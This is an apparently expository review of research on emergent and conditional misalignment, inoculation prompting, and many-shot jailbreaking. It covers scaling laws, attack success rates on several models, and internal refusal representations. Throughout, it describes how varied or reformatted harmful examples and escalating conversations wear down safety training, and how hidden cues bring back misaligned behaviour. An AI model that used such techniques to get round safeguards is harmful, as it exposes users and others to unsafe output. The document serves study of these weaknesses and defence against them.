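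In their simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to capitalise answers, the model wrote Spanish in ordinary letters after training.

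The gradient on an answer's score helps to explain this. It is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers and treating the two habits separately, that the model gives Spanish and capitals a probability of 0.02 each before training, so 1 − p is 0.98 for both. The system prompt raises the probability of Spanish to 0.95, which reduces 1 − p to 0.05 for Spanish but leaves it at 0.98 for capitals. The model therefore has little left to learn about Spanish.

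Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. In line with this explanation, only prompts that described the unwanted behaviour worked. The researchers also taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly, but only because the model had already learned that Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and the researchers don't know why.

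The method also worked against emergent misalignment. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. One dataset contained only odd tastes in art and music, so harmless examples can also cause emergent misalignment.

But the models had still learned some of the broader misconduct. A different system prompt from the one used in training, about the security of their code, could trigger it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to misbehave only in certain contexts.

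### Misconduct tied to a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and found that it can also appear after two other remedies, mixing bad training data with good and fine-tuning on good data afterwards. They tested each model on ordinary questions, then on the same questions with a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was usually a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string.

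| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

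In the last row, the cue was a statement that the answer was for a class. This cue brought out the broad misconduct, not just the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

The paper groups the remedies together, but they left very different amounts of misconduct. Mixing harmless chat with the insecure code kept the misconduct from showing up in ordinary tests, but it was still common when the cue was present. Adding harmless chat after the insecure code almost removed it. The remaining 0.41% was above the untuned model's rate of zero, but it is much weaker evidence of a hidden tendency than the result from mixing.

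Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behavior they were meant to suppress. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the models later gave his name as their own 31% of the time. Adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training cut this rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models. Restoring the prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100% in the models where the inoculation had worked. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many answers, despite meaning the opposite. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back, so the range of triggers is hard to predict.

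Two changes to the training reduced the problem. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that told it to treat every other question normally. Restoring that prompt after training produced misaligned responses to other questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, similar or opposite prompts had no effect.

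The other change was to include the written reasoning behind each wrong answer. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate fell to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment. The reasoning text can't account for most of that drop, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the text and kept only the markers around it.

These results may explain why inoculation looks more successful in practice. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used inoculation to reduce emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the model on its own responses through reinforcement learning, with written reasoning included throughout. But they measured the reduction without the inoculation prompt, so their result doesn't show how the model would behave if the prompt were used again.

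Ordinary safety tests can miss conditional misalignment even when nobody has tried to hide it. In the same Anthropic work, further safety training eliminated misaligned behaviour on chat questions, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks. Agentic tasks are an obvious thing to test, but a developer who doesn't know which training examples were harmful would have little reason to try asking for answers as a Python string.

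## How many examples does it take to overturn fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can leave a behaviour dormant, so that the right cue in the prompt, such as a series of worked examples, brings it back. Researchers have proposed two formulas for how the probability of the behaviour grows with the number of examples. The formulas differ in how much a developer gains by making the behaviour rarer to begin with.

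### A straight line on a log-log plot

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled prompts with exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, then measured the NLL of a misbehaving answer to a final question. They found that the NLL, which registers changes that a count of harmful answers would miss, follows a power law:

NLL = C · n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of shots, and the other three numbers describe the model and the task:

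- C sets the intercept, the height at which the curve starts.
- a is the slope, or how fast the NLL falls as shots are added.
- K is the floor, which the NLL approaches but never reaches.

If K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − a · log n, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. With a positive K, the line flattens as n grows.

Suppose C = 8, a = 0.25 and K = 0. The NLL is 8 after one shot, 4 after 16, 2 after 256 and 1 after 4,096. As probabilities, these are about 0.03%, 2%, 14% and 37%. Each halving of the NLL takes 16 times as many shots, because 16^0.25 = 2. In general, reaching an NLL of L takes (C/L)^(1/a) shots when K = 0. If safety training doubled C to 16, an attacker would need 16 times as many shots to reach the same NLL, for example 16 shots instead of one to reach 8. With a steeper slope of a = 0.5, doubling C would only quadruple the number of shots.

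Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of how likely the behaviour is with no examples. Strictly, the formula is undefined at n = 0, and C + K is the NLL after one example. C also reflects more than the model's willingness to misbehave, because the NLL is for one particular response. A long response can be worded in many ways, so even a fully compliant model would give any one wording a low probability. This isn't a problem for yes-or-no questions, such as the personality tests in the same study.

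The same researchers gave models growing numbers of examples from harmless tests of logic, trivia and common sense, and the NLL of the correct answers also followed power laws. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. This evidence is fairly weak, since many different processes produce power laws. The researchers also showed that two simplified versions of an induction head would produce power laws, but they did not test whether real models work that way.

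### Examples as evidence

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the other formula. It treats the model as if it assigned a probability to each of several behaviours the text might call for, and counts each example as evidence for one of them.

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1 in 100 that the text calls for a misbehaving assistant, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that a misbehaving assistant is twice as likely as a well-behaved one to produce each example. By Bayes' theorem, each example doubles the odds. After seven examples they are 128 to 99, slightly better than even. If the starting probability is 1 in a million, the odds pass even after 20 examples, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

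The full law needs two more steps. Let P₊ be the probability of the next example if the behaviour in the prompt is the right one, and P₋ its probability otherwise. Then

odds after n shots = prior odds × (P₊ / P₋)^(kn)

The efficiency coefficient k allows for examples that count as more or less than one full piece of evidence. The odds give a posterior probability, q = odds / (1 + odds), and the model's probability for the next example is a mixture:

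probability = q · P₊ + (1 − q) · P₋

With P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.4 and k = 1, each shot doubles the odds. The probability of the next example starts near 0.4, reaches 0.6 when the odds are even, and levels off at 0.8. With k = 0.5, the same change would take twice as many shots.

Arora and colleagues derive the law for a prompt that repeats one example, so the law describes average behaviour at best. They add k because real examples differ in length and in how informative they are.

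### What a lower prior buys

The table compares how many shots each law requires to bring a single-token behaviour, such as answering "yes", to a probability of 50%. In the Bayesian column, each shot doubles the odds, and the probability of the behaviour equals the posterior. The power-law column uses a = 0.25 and K = 0. The starting probability is the probability before any shots under the Bayesian law and after one shot under the power law.

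| Starting probability | Shots needed, Bayesian law | Shots needed, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | about 1,950 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | about 31,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | about 158,000 |

The absolute numbers mean little because they depend on an invented ratio and slope. The growth in each column matters more. Lowering the starting probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles the starting NLL, which doubles the number of shots needed under the Bayesian law and multiplies it by 16 under the power law.

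If the power law holds, safety training that makes a behaviour rare enough can make the prompt needed to elicit it too long for the model's context window. If the Bayesian law holds, an attacker may need only a few more examples after the same training.

The laws also differ in the shape of their curves. If the behaviour starts at a probability of 1 in a million under both laws, with the same invented settings, the NLL after ten shots is 6.9 under the Bayesian law and 7.8 under the power law. After 20 shots, the figures are 0.7 and 6.5. The Bayesian curve falls at a steady rate until the behaviour is about as likely as not, then flattens out near zero, while the power-law curve falls more and more slowly from the start. A researcher who stopped at ten shots could easily miss the difference, particularly since the parameters of either law can be adjusted to fit the data.

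### Neither law clearly fits better

Arora and colleagues compared four laws: the power law, a bounded version that levels off at both ends, a logistic curve in the logarithm of n, and their own law. They fitted each to small transformers trained on artificial data and to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability.

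| Law | Small models, whole curve | Small models, predicted from the first 5% | Real models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

For the real models, most differences were not statistically significant, but the Bayesian law did differ significantly from the logistic curve, which had the lower average error.

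The Bayesian law did best when predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5%, which is the most useful test for anyone trying to forecast an attack. But when the laws were fitted to the first 10%, the plain power law predicted the rest better for the three larger sizes of small model (8 to 16 layers).

The fits were also poorer than the averages for real models suggest on the task that matters most here, harmful requests. This dataset, one of six, paired harmful requests with compliant answers, and the measure was the probability that a model would begin its next answer with "Here is how". The Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error exceeded the average probability. The other laws did about as badly for most models. On questions about personality, the Bayesian law's error never exceeded 0.11. The paper's abstract claims that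 Bayesian laws accurately predict when suppressed behaviours return, which is true of the personality tests but not of the harmful requests.

### Does tuning change only the prior?

The Bayesian law is appealing because its parameters are interpretable. If fine-tuning lowers only the prior, the model can still perform the suppressed behaviour, and enough examples will restore it. If fine-tuning also lowers P₊, the model has lost some of its ability to perform the behaviour.

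Arora and colleagues first tested this in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. All five were equally common in the data, and the fitted priors came out roughly equal, as they should. The transformers needed at least three layers to learn from examples in the prompt.

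The researchers then fine-tuned the transformers on sequences from just one of the five processes. After a certain amount of tuning, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards that process, and larger models needed more tuning before this shift. Light tuning changed the prior much more than it changed what the models had learned about each process. Heavier tuning also reduced the probability the models gave to symbols from the other four processes, even in prompts full of examples from them. As tuning increased, every law fitted less well and typical errors rose from around 0.03 to 0.11, so the fitted parameters are least reliable for the most heavily tuned models.

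DPO, which trained the transformers to prefer the same process over the others, did broader damage by lowering the probability of typical symbols from all five processes, including the preferred one. A likely reason is that DPO rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected text, and that gap can widen while both probabilities fall.

The comparison closest to ordinary safety training was between Llama 3.1 8B Base and its instruction-tuned version, Instruct. Tuning lowered the fitted prior for harmful answers and for three unpleasant personalities, but with enough examples the tuned model's posterior still rose to nearly 1. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior and doesn't affect the model's knowledge of the behaviours.

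Their own fitted parameters don't support the word "only":

| Behaviour | k, Base | k, Instruct | P₊, Base | P₊, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a harmful answer | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(The ranges cover answers that match the personality and answers that match its opposite.)

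For harmful answers, tuning more than halved P₊. Under the fitted law, the tuned model has only a 39% chance of opening with "Here is how" even when the posterior is near 1, compared with 85% for the base model. On the personality questions, tuning raised P₊, and the tuned model ended up copying the pattern almost perfectly. Tuning also changed the efficiency coefficient, but that coefficient doesn't measure learning speed by itself, because the evidence in each shot also depends on the ratio of P₊ to P₋. Different combinations of these parameters can produce similar curves, so the individual values are uncertain, and there is stronger support for the finding that the behaviour returns.

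A k as small as 0.035 means that it took about 29 harmful examples to move the tuned model as far as one independent example would move an ideal Bayesian.

### Discounted evidence and steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a way to connect the two laws. It keeps the idea of examples as evidence but lets each further example count for less:

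log odds = b + g · n^(1−d) + s · m

The number b is the logarithm of the prior odds, g is the strength of the evidence, and d is the discount. In the last term, which covers activation steering, m is how strongly the experimenter pushes the activations towards the behaviour and s is the effect of each unit of push. In this account, steering changes the prior, examples supply the evidence, and the two effects add up.

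The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds reach zero. Solving for n gives

n = (−(b + s · m) / g)^(1/(1−d))

With a prior of 1 in 100 again, b = −4.6. If g = 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the model without steering needs 7 shots when d = 0 and 44 when d = 0.5. Steering that adds 2.3 would halve the distance to zero and cut the 44 shots to 11.

The discount d also determines how many more shots a lower prior requires. Making b twice as negative doubles the number of shots if d = 0, quadruples it if d = 0.5 and multiplies it by 16 if d = 0.75, which matches the power law with a slope of 0.25. The two laws still give curves of different shapes, but for the effect of a lower prior they are the ends of a range, and it is possible to measure where a given model falls between them.

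The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from five personas (three malicious personalities and two forms of nihilism). The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. Its predictions of how many examples were needed to reach even odds had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers.

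These figures are impressive, but the test was somewhat favourable. The researchers held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths, so the result gives little evidence about whether behaviour on short prompts can predict behaviour on long ones. They also chose datasets on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. The formula would need another parameter to fit a behaviour that plateaus halfway, as the harmful answers did in Arora's fit. Steering followed the formula only at moderate strengths and had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini.

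### A polynomial with a ceiling

Examples in the prompt can gradually weaken the effect of fine-tuning, even in a model that was never trained on text. In *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 1.2 million parameters on prompts containing points from random polynomials of degree 11 or less. For each prompt, the model had to predict the polynomial's value at a new position.

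They then fine-tuned it to clamp its answers. If the curve rose above a fixed threshold, the model had to output the threshold instead. This is a toy version of refusal, since the model must withhold an answer it can calculate.

Wilcoxson and colleagues tried to override the clamp by filling the prompt with unclamped points and asking about a position where the true height was above the threshold. The more unclamped points the prompt contained, the more often the model broke the clamp. Clamped points in the prompt also partly induced clamping before any fine-tuning. The model predicted a smoothed version of a clamped curve, but it could revert to the unclamped curve in regions where the prompt had no examples.

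This shows that the effect doesn't depend on personas, an understanding of harm or anything else specific to language. It is less useful for measuring how many examples it takes to overturn fine-tuning. With only a few points, the model can't determine the polynomial, so it may stay under the threshold because it hasn't inferred that the true answer is higher. Some of the rise in answers above the threshold could come from a better estimate of the curve rather than a weaker effect of fine-tuning. Prompts with the same number of points but different shares of clamped points would separate the two explanations.

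### A proof that a misaligning prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions no amount of safety training is enough. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and make three assumptions about a model:

- Its probabilities for text are a mixture of an ill-behaved component, with weight w, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − w. The weight w can be tiny but not zero.
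- The ill-behaved component stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its average score is at most γ, which is some number below zero.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text from the ill-behaved component, each new sentence gives on average more than β units of evidence for that component, however long the text already is.

Then for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

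(1/β) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof constructs the prompt by drawing sentences from the ill-behaved component. Each sentence raises that component's share of the mixture until it dominates. The same Bayesian law applies, with e^β as the typical likelihood ratio per sentence, so the prompt's length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

Wolf and colleagues could not extract a real ill-behaved component from Llama 2 13B Chat, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used that instead. For the behaviours they examined, they estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the values least favourable to the attacker give (30 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 5, or about seven sentences. A fitted curve suggested that the chat model would become disagreeable after about three sentences, which is roughly when it did.

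The same framework covers a few countermeasures, in some cases under further assumptions. A well-behaved opening prompt lengthens the required attack in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more. Picking the best of N responses adds only log(N)/β sentences to the required attack. With β = 20, choosing from 100 responses would add less than a quarter of a sentence.

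The theorem depends mostly on its assumptions, and the one that could fail is that the mixture contains a component that stays bad in every context. The updating isn't really a separate assumption, because if a model's probabilities are a mixture of this kind, conditioning on a prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. But suppose a model misbehaves in each sentence with a probability of exactly 0.01, whatever came before. Bad behaviour has a nonzero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because a run of n bad sentences has a probability of 0.01^n, which shrinks too fast for any fixed w. The abstract's broader claim that prompts can trigger any behaviour with a finite probability therefore holds only within the framework.

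Real models are clearly not like that example, since examples in the prompt do change their behaviour. But a model might escape the theorem's conclusion if it reliably recovered after a long run of bad text, because it would then contain no persistently bad component, however often it misbehaved.

Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF may partly defeat its own purpose by making bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence counts for more. They estimated β for a pretrained Llama 2 model at about a fifth of its value for the chat model. With invented numbers, if training raised log(1/w) from 6 to 18 and β from 4 to 20, the main part of the required length would fall from 1.5 sentences to 0.9. The estimates of β depend on how well the badly behaved copy represents a component of the original model.

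### Are language models Bayesian?

A curve can look Bayesian even if the model isn't doing Bayesian inference. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this using data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. A Bayesian model of such data must have the martingale property, meaning its predictions stay the same on average as it generates more data for itself.

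Suppose a model has seen 50 coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next one. If it generates the next 30 tosses many times, and we average its predictions for the toss after each run, the average should still be 0.6, because the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin. If the average drifts to 0.7, the model's own output has changed its predictions without new evidence.

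Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4:

- After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 mostly failed. When they generated 100 more, failures were more common.
- On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in other settings.
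- On short invented records of patients' symptoms and diseases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

As the models observed more tosses, their uncertainty shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but close to that rate in Mistral and the largest GPT-3.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This conclusion is well supported for exact Bayesian inference and agrees with Kossen's finding that later examples count for more than earlier ones. The tests are weaker evidence against the claim that models are roughly Bayesian over a few dozen examples. Small errors accumulate when a model generates a long sequence of examples itself, but an attacker's prompt supplies the examples. The tests also used simple, artificial data and models that are now several generations old.

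Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove it, because other laws fit equally well. The martingale tests are more relevant to their law, which assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, than to the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, which allows components that are sensitive to order.

The tests may also matter more for tuned models than for base ones. On the coin tosses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason. The pattern is inconsistent, since GPT-3.5 did best on the bell-curve data. But if tuning does make models less Bayesian, a fitted prior measures the effects of safety training less reliably than those of pretraining.

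## How do attackers turn in-context learning against safety training?

Safety training makes a model less likely to answer harmful requests, but examples in the prompt can make it more likely again. An attacker who writes the prompt chooses the number, topic and format of the examples. The main study of these choices dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

### From a few examples to hundreds

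Early versions of the attack used only a handful of examples. Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang (2023) called it an in-context attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. (A different group swapped labels in the same year.) The prompt shows an assistant complying with a few harmful requests and ends with the attacker's own request. According to Anil and colleagues, the 2023 study found that the attack could work even when the examples did not match the final request.

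Very few examples are enough to make some models give unsafe answers. In *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024) collected 418 harmful questions with compliant answers in Italian and tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On average, 68% of the models' answers were unsafe after one example and 84% after 32. GPT-4 classified the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 99% of a sample of 300.

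However, the study reports no results for prompts without examples or for prompts in English, so the 68% could reflect the first example, the language or weak safety training. Language is a plausible cause because Kotha and colleagues found that translating a prompt could bring back outputs that safety training had suppressed. The two Qwen models gave fewer unsafe answers than the others but responded more strongly to extra examples. Pernisi and colleagues suggest that Qwen's multilingual training protected it, although the models differ in many other ways.

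Models that refuse more reliably need longer prompts. Anil and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking in three settings:

- The model receives requests for harmful help, for example with weapons or disinformation.
- The model answers yes-or-no questions from personality tests, and the examples give the answers of someone with a malicious personality, such as a psychopath.
- The model receives harmless questions, and the examples answer such questions with insults.

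On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, the attack never worked with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The success rate for the harmful requests had not levelled off when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also gave the personality tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the malicious answers.

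These settings don't all measure the same kind of danger. A model can score as malicious on a yes-or-no test just by continuing a pattern of answers, but it also needs knowledge to give a useful answer to a dangerous request. For the harmful requests, an automatic classifier checked whether the model had refused, so a compliant answer could count as a success even if it was wrong or useless. The classifier could also make the opposite error. When Pernisi and colleagues gave the smallest Gemma model 32 examples, it produced some nonsense, which the classifier labelled safe.

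A separate part of Anil's team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Against Claude 2.0, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded more often than any other attack in the benchmark. Combining it with another known jailbreak raised the rate of harmful answers at every prompt length, so fewer examples were needed. A third kind of attack, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, had a large effect without examples but a much smaller one in long prompts.

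### Topic, format and size

The variety of the examples matters as well as their number. In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, the final request always involved deception. Examples about discrimination alone failed to produce harmful answers, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. Most of the other categories they tested followed the same pattern. Developers therefore can't assume that an attacker needs examples of the behaviour the attack is meant to produce.

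*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers a Bayesian explanation, developed for prompts that can include images. As in the Bayesian law, each harmful example adds evidence for a harmful mode of behaviour, but similar examples together add less because they are partly redundant.

To see how much this could matter, consider a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose the prior probability of the harmful mode is 1 in 100, a log odds of −4.6. Each harmful example adds 1 to the log odds, but each pair of examples on the same topic subtracts 0.2 for overlap.

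| Six examples | Evidence added | Final log odds | Probability of harmful mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one topic (15 overlapping pairs) | 6 − 3 = 3 | −1.6 | 17% |
| On six topics | 6 | 1.4 | 80% |

Besides redundancy, another possible explanation is that the model infers a narrow rule from the examples. Examples about discrimination are consistent with an assistant that misbehaves only on that topic, and such an assistant would still refuse a request about deception. But examples on one topic can also affect behavior on others, as Gemini's response to reckless financial advice showed.

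Changing the format of the prompt had a different effect from changing its topic. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with question and answer labels. On the insult test, these changes shifted the intercept of the power law but left its slope about the same. If anything, the unusual formats made the attack more effective. They suggest that safety training had covered these formats less well, which is close to Kotha's explanation for the effect of translation.

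This is consistent with Liu's finding that Gemini copied bad advice from demonstrations but not from documents, because all of Anil's formats presented a dialogue to continue. Anil and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of the unusual labels grew more similar to those of the standard labels as the number of examples increased, so the model was apparently learning from the prompt which speaker was the assistant.

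Within the Claude 2.0 family, attacks on larger models tended to need fewer examples, because the NLL of harmful answers fell faster as the number of examples grew. Anil and colleagues warned that future models might be even more vulnerable for this reason. Larger models had also been better at following swapped labels.

### Results on newer models

Chen and colleagues tested two later models from OpenAI and Google and two small open models. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each model answered harmfully under three attacks. The second attack starts with mild requests and escalates over several turns, and the third adapts to the model's replies.

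| Model | Many-shot | Gradual escalation | Adaptive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.5% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 39.5% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

The paper labels these as results with 32 examples, but its text reports that Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256, and that Llama's reached 63.5% at 64. The many-shot column may therefore show each model's highest rate. An automatic classifier judged all the answers, and the paper gives no rates for the same requests without an attack.

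The two large commercial models resisted many-shot prompts much better than the small open ones. In a separate test with 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had similarly low rates of 10.7% and 12.1%. The finding that larger models learn faster from harmful examples may still hold, because safety training also differs between developers, but size alone doesn't determine the outcome. More examples didn't always help the attacker, since Llama's rate peaked at 64 examples.

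Many-shot jailbreaking was also no longer the most effective attack. Against GPT-4o, the two conversational attacks succeeded four to nine times as often, possibly because the model writes half of the conversation itself. If it answers a mild request, its reply becomes an example of compliance that doesn't look forged. The attacker can also react to refusals, which isn't possible with a fixed prompt.

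Developers have since released newer models than any in the table. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how in-context learning can work against safety training in GPT-5.4. The small test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 resisted demonstrations of bad advice doesn't show how often many-shot attacks would succeed against those models, because its questions were not harmful requests that they would normally refuse. The 2024 figures don't show this either, because safety training and the filters around the models have changed.

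### The refusal direction

To find out why an attack works, researchers have looked for activations that differ between requests a model refuses and requests it answers. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, describe a method that Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024:

1. Run the model on simple harmful requests and on harmless ones, and record the activations at the end of each request.
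2. Average the activations for each group, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.
3. Do this at several layers, keep the difference that works best on separate prompts, and scale it to a length of one.

In an example with invented numbers, the average activation is (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction, (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying an activation's numbers by the matching numbers in the refusal direction and adding the results measures how far the activation points in that direction. The harmful average scores 0.8·5 + 0.6·1 = 4.6, and the harmless average scores 0.8·1 − 0.6·2 = −0.4. A new request with the activation (2, −1) scores 1.0, which is closer to the harmless average.

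Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing, which is evidence that the direction helps cause refusals. But a single direction is a simplification, and later researchers have described refusal as a cone spanning several directions.

The direction also reflects both the harm in a request and the coming refusal, because the method compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. Harm and refusal ordinarily occur together, but in a successful jailbreak the model answers a harmful request. A high score could then mean that the model has registered the harm, that it is partly inclined to refuse, or both.

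A model's position along such a direction can predict how vulnerable it is to attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares models in different "operational states" and finds that a state's average position on a refusal-related axis correlates with how often attacks succeed in that state. The paper doesn't claim that the position causes the difference in attack success.

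### A harmful question that drifts

Chen and colleagues examined how a many-shot prompt changes the activations for one harmful question. They first recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for harmful and harmless prompts that contained no examples. They then reduced each prompt's activations to two numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most, and plotted them. The harmful and harmless prompts formed separate regions on the plot.

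Next they put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the question and plotted its activations at the last token. With one example, the activations stayed in the harmful region. With 16, they had moved into the harmless region, and those for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between the two. Both models showed this drift, even though the question's wording never changed.

The plot shows only two of the thousands of numbers in each activation, so it doesn't reveal whether the others still distinguish the question from a harmless one. It also lacks a comparison with harmless examples. The prompts that define the two regions stood alone, while the attacked question followed up to 16 exchanges, and any long dialogue in which an assistant answers every question might shift the last token's activation in the same direction.

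The study also doesn't show that the drift causes the model to comply. Chen and colleagues plot activations for up to 16 examples but report success rates only for 32 or more, so it is unclear whether refusals stop as the question crosses into the harmless region. A direct test would shift the activation back while leaving the examples in place, and check whether the refusals return.

### Is the drift a form of fine-tuning?

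Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit malicious fine-tuning. On their account, reading N harmful examples changes the model's activations as training on those examples would. The implicit weight update that Dherin and colleagues derived exists for any text, so the argument needs a second step:

Z\*(x) := Z(x; θ − (η/N) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N))

Here Z(x; θ) is the activation for question x in a model with weights θ, gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on harmful example i, and η is the size of the training step. Z\*(x) is the activation when the examples are in the prompt.

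The sign := means "is defined as", so the equation assumes what the argument was meant to prove, that putting examples in the prompt has the same effect as a training step on them. The rest of the derivation is a first-order approximation of how much a small change in the weights shifts the activation, and it would apply equally to training on any other text, such as recipes.

The formula also doesn't easily explain why the drift grows with more examples. It averages the gradients over the N examples, so for similar examples the result hardly depends on N. If each example alone would move the activation by 2 units, then 16 of them together would move it by (16 × 2)/16 = 2 units. In the plot, however, 16 examples move it much further than one does. Increasing η with N would make the predicted drift grow, but the approximation is reliable only for small steps.

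The natural test is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and check whether its activations for many different questions move in the same direction as they do when the examples are in the prompt. Chen and colleagues didn't run this test. Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on ordinary tasks in Llama 7B and found clear differences, so the outcome isn't obvious. For now, malicious fine-tuning is only an analogy for the drift. The Bayesian account fits the plot just as well, since a model that became steadily more confident in the harmful mode could also produce an orderly shift.

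### Does the model still register harm?

If the drift means the model now represents the question as harmless, there might be no sign of harm left inside the model. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) report evidence for something close to this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the text to perform it on. Some combinations counted as unsafe, and safety fine-tuning taught the models to answer those with a "null" token that stood for refusal.

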